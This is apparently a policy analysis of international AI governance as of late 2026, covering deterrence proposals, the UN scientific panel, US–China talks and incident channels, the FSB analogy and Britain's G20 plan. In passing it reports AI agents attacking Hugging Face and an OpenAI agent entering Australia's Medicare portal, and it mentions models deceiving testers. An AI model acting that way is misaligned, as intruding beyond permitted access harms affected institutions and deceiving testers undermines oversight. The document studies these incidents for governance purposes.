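Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager searched the history of military technology for precedents and found that only one kind of multilateral regime has a strong record for powerful weapons. It combines non-proliferation with norms of use, so the few states that have the technology agree to keep it from spreading and to limit their own use of it. The non-proliferation treaty limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and a long-standing taboo discourages their use. Under a similar regime for AI, the leading states might restrict the sale of chips and the release of dangerous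 models, and keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

This would need far fewer signatures than a universal treaty. But it depends on the technology staying with a few states, which is unlikely because open models lag only briefly behind the leading ones. It would also repeat the division that many developing countries resent in the nuclear treaty, and it would do little about the race between the leading states, since they would go on developing AI.

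In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states rely on a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side knows that an attack would bring its own ruin. A state that saw a rival about to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would sabotage the project, first with covert operations against its training runs and if necessary with physical attacks on its data centres. Expecting sabotage, no state would try to gain such a monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that something close to this situation already exists. To make it more stable, they propose that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

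This kind of deterrence requires no signed agreement and little trust, an advantage when treaties are collapsing. But nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes intolerable, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A government would have to strike before the danger was certain, possibly at a country with nuclear weapons. Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but both countries still bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

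The threat of sabotage could also reduce the openness it depends on. A government that expects sabotage has a strong reason to bury or scatter its data centres, which would make its projects harder to see and its rivals more nervous. Those rivals would still have to detect a dangerous project within months, as they would under a treaty, but without the right to send inspectors.

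## The three institutions proposed, and what exists in 2026

In 2023 Bremmer and Suleyman proposed three permanent institutions that they hoped could make distrust between rival states less dangerous. By December 2026 governments had set up a scientific panel and agreed in outline on a US–China warning channel, but they had not created the proposed crisis board.

| Proposal | Model | What exists | What is missing |
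|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on AI | The UN climate panel | A UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report | American support, and a right to see companies' evidence |
| Arms control-style regime for the United States, China and their companies | Nuclear arms control | A dialogue, a planned channel for incidents and a reported understanding on military decisions | Limits, inspections, companies and a definition of an incident |
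| Geotechnology Stability Board | The Financial Stability Board | A network of national AI institutes without China, and a British plan for a G20 agreement | The board itself, and national regulators for it to coordinate |

### A climate panel for AI

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted their panel to answer questions as basic as what AI is and what harm it might do, because governments can hardly negotiate limits on a danger they describe differently. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depending on how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm it would do. A panel trusted by both Washington and Beijing could therefore change how each wants to act in the race, even before either signs an agreement.

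The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the climate panel, the IPCC, in 1988. Hundreds of unpaid scientists review published studies and write its reports in cycles of five to eight years, but the panel does no research itself. Governments then approve the summary line by line, while the scientists make sure it still matches the evidence. A government that has approved every line cannot easily disown the findings later, but the process is slow and encourages governments to haggle over the wording. In December 2015, governments asked for a special report on 1.5 degrees of warming, and they received it in October 2018.

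Bremmer was involved in the origins of the AI version. He sat on the UN advisory body whose final report, published in September 2024, included a scientific panel among its seven recommendations. A week later, 21 researchers and policy specialists, including some members of the advisory body, signed a declaration supporting a shared scientific understanding of AI (GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"*).

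The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not government representatives, and no more than two may share a nationality. They publish a yearly summary that may inform policy but not prescribe it, and their work does not cover military AI. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, and one of its diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

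The panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva that July, five months after its appointment. In September it issued a brief on AI agents, which covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The brief appeared about two months after the attack, sooner than any IPCC report has followed an event it described.

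An older body does similar work. After the Bletchley summit of November 2023, governments asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts write it, and nominees from some 30 countries comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to include. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. The United States supported the first edition but did not endorse the second, according to TIME.

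Both bodies work fast by the standards of international science, but a yearly report still soon goes out of date. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by about four months, so an ability that only closed models had in July may be freely available by November. Short briefs on single events or dangers suit the subject better, and the UN panel has shown it can produce them.

Independence is harder to secure because the companies that build frontier AI hold much of the evidence about it, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves. The panel cannot demand evidence that a company withholds, and its brief on agents appeared only after OpenAI had published its own account of the attack. Stokel-Walker links to a commentary that found the preliminary report had not established the panel's independence. National bodies such as AISI test some models before release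 and could pass on what they learn, but they have access only because companies agree to it.

The UN panel also lacks the political backing the IPCC had when it began. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and the US government opposed the panel's appointment. The IPCC is losing that backing too, since the United States announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

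Bremmer and Suleyman's second proposal was much more demanding. They wanted the United States and China to find areas of agreement, perhaps policed by a third party, and to monitor the hardware behind the most dangerous systems. Talks between the two governments have so far dealt with warnings and good practice, and neither has offered to limit anything it is building.

US and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and did not hold another. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was planning talks with China on AI.

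Each side has said that the other needed the talks. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington feared losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July (Asia Times (2026)). Trump told reporters, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," and put the lead at a year or more (Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026)). In January, Epoch AI estimated that the lead was seven months on average.

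Trump and Xi reached their agreement during Xi's visit to Washington in late September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) includes the White House text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both the White House and Chinese texts. The table also includes what each side reported from their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

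| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
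| Military decisions (Shenzhen) | Humans must always be involved | Xi asked that AI always remain under human control |

The September texts are nearly identical in substance, so the two governments agreed on something, though not much. The difference in terminology looks like politeness on Beijing's part. Its foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's report that Xi liked the new name (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*), and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) did not use it.

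The leaders disagreed more about how AI should develop. Before the summit, Trump wrote that both he and China wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". At the White House, Xi spoke of a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Trump then ruled out "putting on brakes" or opening American technology to China.

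Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, and to tell each other directly about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). One aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between them.

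Even rivals would benefit from sharing test methods. If a Chinese laboratory learned a better way to tell that a model was deceiving its testers, Americans would be safer too. But the best tests for dangerous abilities also show a developer how close its model is to having them, so each government will probably keep some tests secret.

### The understanding on military decisions

Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement on military decisions loosely in the interview where he announced it. According to AsiaOne, he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The second version would allow an autonomous drone to attack a single vehicle, while the first might not.

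The Chinese account is vaguer still. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi only asks for human control of AI and does not mention armed forces. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints the Chinese account alongside Bessent's, and only Bessent's describes a military agreement. The White House had not published its own account when Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* described the Chinese one.

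Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding was narrower, but both governments put it in writing. Until they do the same with the Shenzhen understanding, other countries have only an American minister's interview as evidence of it, and Beijing could later say it had agreed to less. Even with a written promise, compliance would be very hard to verify.

The two governments have used shared words for different things before. After the Beijing summit in May, both announced a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their statements and found that the Americans presented it as a set of deals and the Chinese as a doctrine. In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for this relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

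### What the warning channel would need

An earlier agreement shows how much detail a warning system requires. The Soviet Union kept quiet about the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until Swedish workers detected the fallout two days later. That September, governments adopted a convention on early notification, which the United States and China joined. It applies when radioactive material may cross a border and endanger people in another country. The state where the accident happened must immediately report its time, place and nature, and must answer requests for further information. Every member also names a contact point.

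The US–China channel has no public equivalent to any of these terms. In September, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November Bessent had said that either country should be able to send a prompt warning about its own models, but had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). AsiaOne quotes him on military decisions and chips in the interview he gave after Shenzhen, but not on the channel.

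Paul Triolo told VOA he thinks the channel needs dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA she would separate accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and would want both leaders to be told quickly about any incident involving nuclear command systems.

If an American AI agent got into a Chinese ministry's computers, as one did into Australia's Medicare portal, Washington would first have to hear about it from the company. No federal law requires the company to report it. An official would then have to send China a warning that revealed something about the agent's abilities and a weakness in Chinese systems. Beijing would have only Washington's word that the intrusion was an accident. A warning might still be better than letting China find the agent itself and assume the worst, but officials would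 be more likely to send one if they had agreed on the procedure beforehand.

They would also have to answer each other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although their ministries had had a direct telephone link since 2008. In September 2026 the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, but the Chinese statement gave few details.

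Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these limited results may be nearly the most that current relations allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be satisfied at first with a conversation about how each country sees the risks. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips, and that early success there could build trust. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

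### How the Financial Stability Board works without binding powers

Bremmer and Suleyman's third proposal, the Geotechnology Stability Board, would watch for threats to the whole system and coordinate the response to a crisis. It would also deal directly with the largest technology companies, much as financial supervisors do with banks too large to fail safely. The body it is modelled on has no power to issue binding orders.

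The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009, during the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 25 jurisdictions, including the United States and China, along with bodies such as the IMF. They decide by consensus, and their charter creates no legal obligations.

The board's members look for weaknesses in the financial system and agree on a standard, often one that a specialist committee has written. Each government then puts the standard into its own law, which makes it binding on banks. Members review one another's progress and publish the results. In 2011, for example, the board published a list of the world's most important banks, which it updates every year. National regulators require these banks to hold extra capital to absorb larger losses. The 2025 list contains 29 banks, eight of them American and five Chinese.

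The reviews have some force because they are public, and investors may charge more to lend to a country with a poor record. In 2011 the board named Libya and Venezuela as uncooperative. But a government can ignore an agreed standard when it matters most. Credit Suisse was on the list of important banks and had a plan for failing in an orderly way. When it collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities set the plan aside and arranged a takeover by UBS.

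### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks down

In both finance and frontier AI, a few large companies matter most, and trouble at one of them can cross borders within hours. Loans connect banks in the way that shared software connects computer systems, so an AI model that finds a flaw in a common program threatens every organisation that uses it. China's membership of the FSB also shows that China and the United States can belong to the same technical body despite their rivalry.

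The interests involved are less alike. When a large bank fails, foreign banks that lent to it lose money at once, so their regulators want it to be safe, whereas an AI laboratory's foreign rivals gain time if it has to pause. All governments would lose from an AI that nobody controlled, but they disagree about how likely that is, while regulators in 2009 already knew that banks could fail. Central bankers also usually want much the same thing, but Washington and Beijing each want an advantage from AI that the other will not have.

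A second difference is that the FSB coordinates national authorities that can already inspect banks and demand their records. International standards for bank capital were also two decades old when it began. The European Commission now has comparable powers over AI developers, but no American federal agency does. A Geotechnology Stability Board could therefore agree on an excellent standard that nobody could enforce in the United States, which has the most important AI companies.

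Finance ministers set up the FSB's predecessor, a smaller and weaker body without China, in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis. It did not prevent the 2008 crisis, and governments strengthened it into the FSB only afterwards. An AI board created in the same way would arrive after the disaster that Bremmer and Suleyman want it to prevent.

The existing board can already do part of the work. In late summer 2026 its chair told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Bank regulators have the authority to act on that warning, but they have no authority over a laboratory's research models.

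### The network of national institutes

The closest thing to a technical board for frontier AI is a network of national AI safety institutes, which Britain now coordinates. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. Members have tested models together to see whether their methods give the same results, including in languages other than English, and have tried out ways to test AI agents.

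This is the part of the FSB's work that comes before a standard. If institutes in Tokyo and London can run the same test and get the same result, governments can write rules that refer to that test. In December 2025 the members renamed the network to refer to measurement, evaluation and science instead of safety, which describes this work accurately.

The network does little else of what was proposed. It does not review whether members carry out agreed standards, and most of the institutes have no power over companies. China does not belong to it, although Chinese research bodies formed their own AI safety association in 2025. The network also did not provide an early warning in the Medicare case, and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned about the OpenAI agent more than a week after the company had reported it. A contact list of institutes, with a duty to use it, would be a simple improvement.

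### The American case against new bodies

The United States has tried to stop other governments from creating new AI regulators. At a meeting in North Carolina in early September, G20 members unanimously endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text. Under the principles, governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it, and consider the drawbacks of delay (Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*). G20 leaders are due to adopt the text in Miami.

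The administration's main reason is economic growth. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who attended the meeting, added that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone while the technology is still developing. Control of a global body is also at issue, because Trump wants Americans to manage AI's risks. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management, ANI reports.

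Relying on sector regulators alone would leave some AI systems unsupervised, even though these regulators know their own fields and a new body could easily write rules for the wrong dangers. A research agent that enters foreign computers belongs to no sector, so neither a medicines regulator nor an aviation authority would have supervised the one that entered the Medicare portal.

The unanimous vote in North Carolina probably overstates how much governments agree. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) notes that members still differ widely on oversight and safety. The EU could accept the text without closing its existing AI Office. Stan argues that such wording still matters because national governments cite it when they make domestic policy. The wording also changes with the host. In November 2025, G20 leaders in Johannesburg adopted a declaration that treated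 AI mainly as a means of inclusive development, and the United States took no part (Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*).

### China's proposed organisation

China supported the Carolina Principles, yet it has proposed its own new international body. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

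The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the Chinese organisation would promote cooperation and access to AI rather than license or inspect models. That approach appeals to countries that want AI more than they fear it, and the partnerships that China announced in Shanghai in July 2026 were mostly with the global South. These partnerships could also bring customers to Chinese companies and give Beijing allies when governments negotiate technical standards.

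Beijing distrusts safety rules that Americans write. In the week of the North Carolina meeting, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its best models from China. Chinese officials have grounds for suspicion, because the United States has restricted China's access to chips since 2022. But an organisation that mainly spread AI more widely would do nothing about the dangers that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted a board to address.

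### The United Nations and the Bridgetown summit

The UN's claim to a role rests on its universal membership. At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier. While chairing the Security Council, France held the Council's first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes knowledge of cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to get. But the United States and China can each veto a Council resolution.

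Governments created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance along with the scientific panel. The Dialogue lets governments and others discuss the panel's findings, but it cannot make rules. More than 3,000 people attended its first session, in Geneva in July, according to Stokel-Walker. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped set up both bodies, expects no material change in the short run. Governments can next review the two bodies, and perhaps strengthen them, in 2027 or 2028.

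Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, favours a smaller role for the UN. She thinks countries should handle whatever they can at home, while the UN concentrates on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. This would suit countries that cannot afford their own monitoring systems. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only some companies and their home governments can slow AI down. She thinks the UN can still make sure other countries are more than "the track that the AI race is run on".

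António Guterres went further at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held on 23 November. He called for an international framework to manage AI's risks, with credible and independent oversight (WAM (2026)). He wanted countries to use the same terms, make their safety assessments comparable, share lessons from serious incidents and learn to test AI in local conditions, but not to adopt identical rules. A model that refuses dangerous requests in English might answer them in Swahili, for instance, and a developer in California may never test for that.

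Guterres has proposed a global fund to pay for such skills, and a UN-supported network already has 27 training and research centres in five regions. This is the least controversial part of his plan. Independent oversight would need the consent of the governments that host the companies, and Trump ruled out global regulation four days before the summit.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and wants to use the position to help countries reach an agreement on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" and that elected governments should make the fundamental decisions about AI. He cited the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups drew up principles that each country then carried out (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026)).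 The FSB came out of the same effort, under Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20. Burnham is borrowing the method behind Bremmer and Suleyman's third proposal, but he has not proposed a permanent board.

On 30 November Prime Minister Burnham gave Parliament four principles for what his government calls the Manchester Compact. People must be able to control AI, laboratories must be open about new discoveries, independent experts must verify how developers manage risks, and governments should make the most of the benefits. The compact would also call for incident reporting, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Britain will try to reach international agreement on the compact before passing its own dedicated AI law, although members of Parliament want stronger domestic oversight (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international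 agreement on AI regulation* (2026)).

Putting the agreement first makes practical sense because common standards would spare companies a separate British set. But it also means Britain is asking others to accept duties that it has not yet imposed on anyone. A British law could have served as a trial version of the compact, as California's law did for other American states.

Politico interviewed officials, ministers and technology executives about the plan, and the Greek news site Enikos describes its report in detail. Some in the government expect countries to begin with technical standards, many of them already in preparation, which companies could largely supervise themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. One insider described the approach as close to a "coalition of the willing", and another said success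 would be a huge victory for middle powers.

A coalition without the two leading powers could agree on tests and share warnings, and its large markets could make access conditional on meeting the standards. It could not restrain a laboratory's internal research in California or Hangzhou. Even the first step may be slow. Andrew Strait, who worked at AISI until August, expects that fully developed standards would take years. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs the parliamentary group on AI, thinks the four principles need much more work. One MP from Burnham's own party complained that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted.

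Burnham will take over the G20 chair from Trump in Miami. British officials expect no separate session on AI there, but plan to promote the four principles in private. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate for Britain in the G20, says officials usually meet in the preceding winter and in March to settle what a summit might agree. The leaders are to meet in Manchester in November 2027, which Burnham told MPs would be too late to agree on safeguards.
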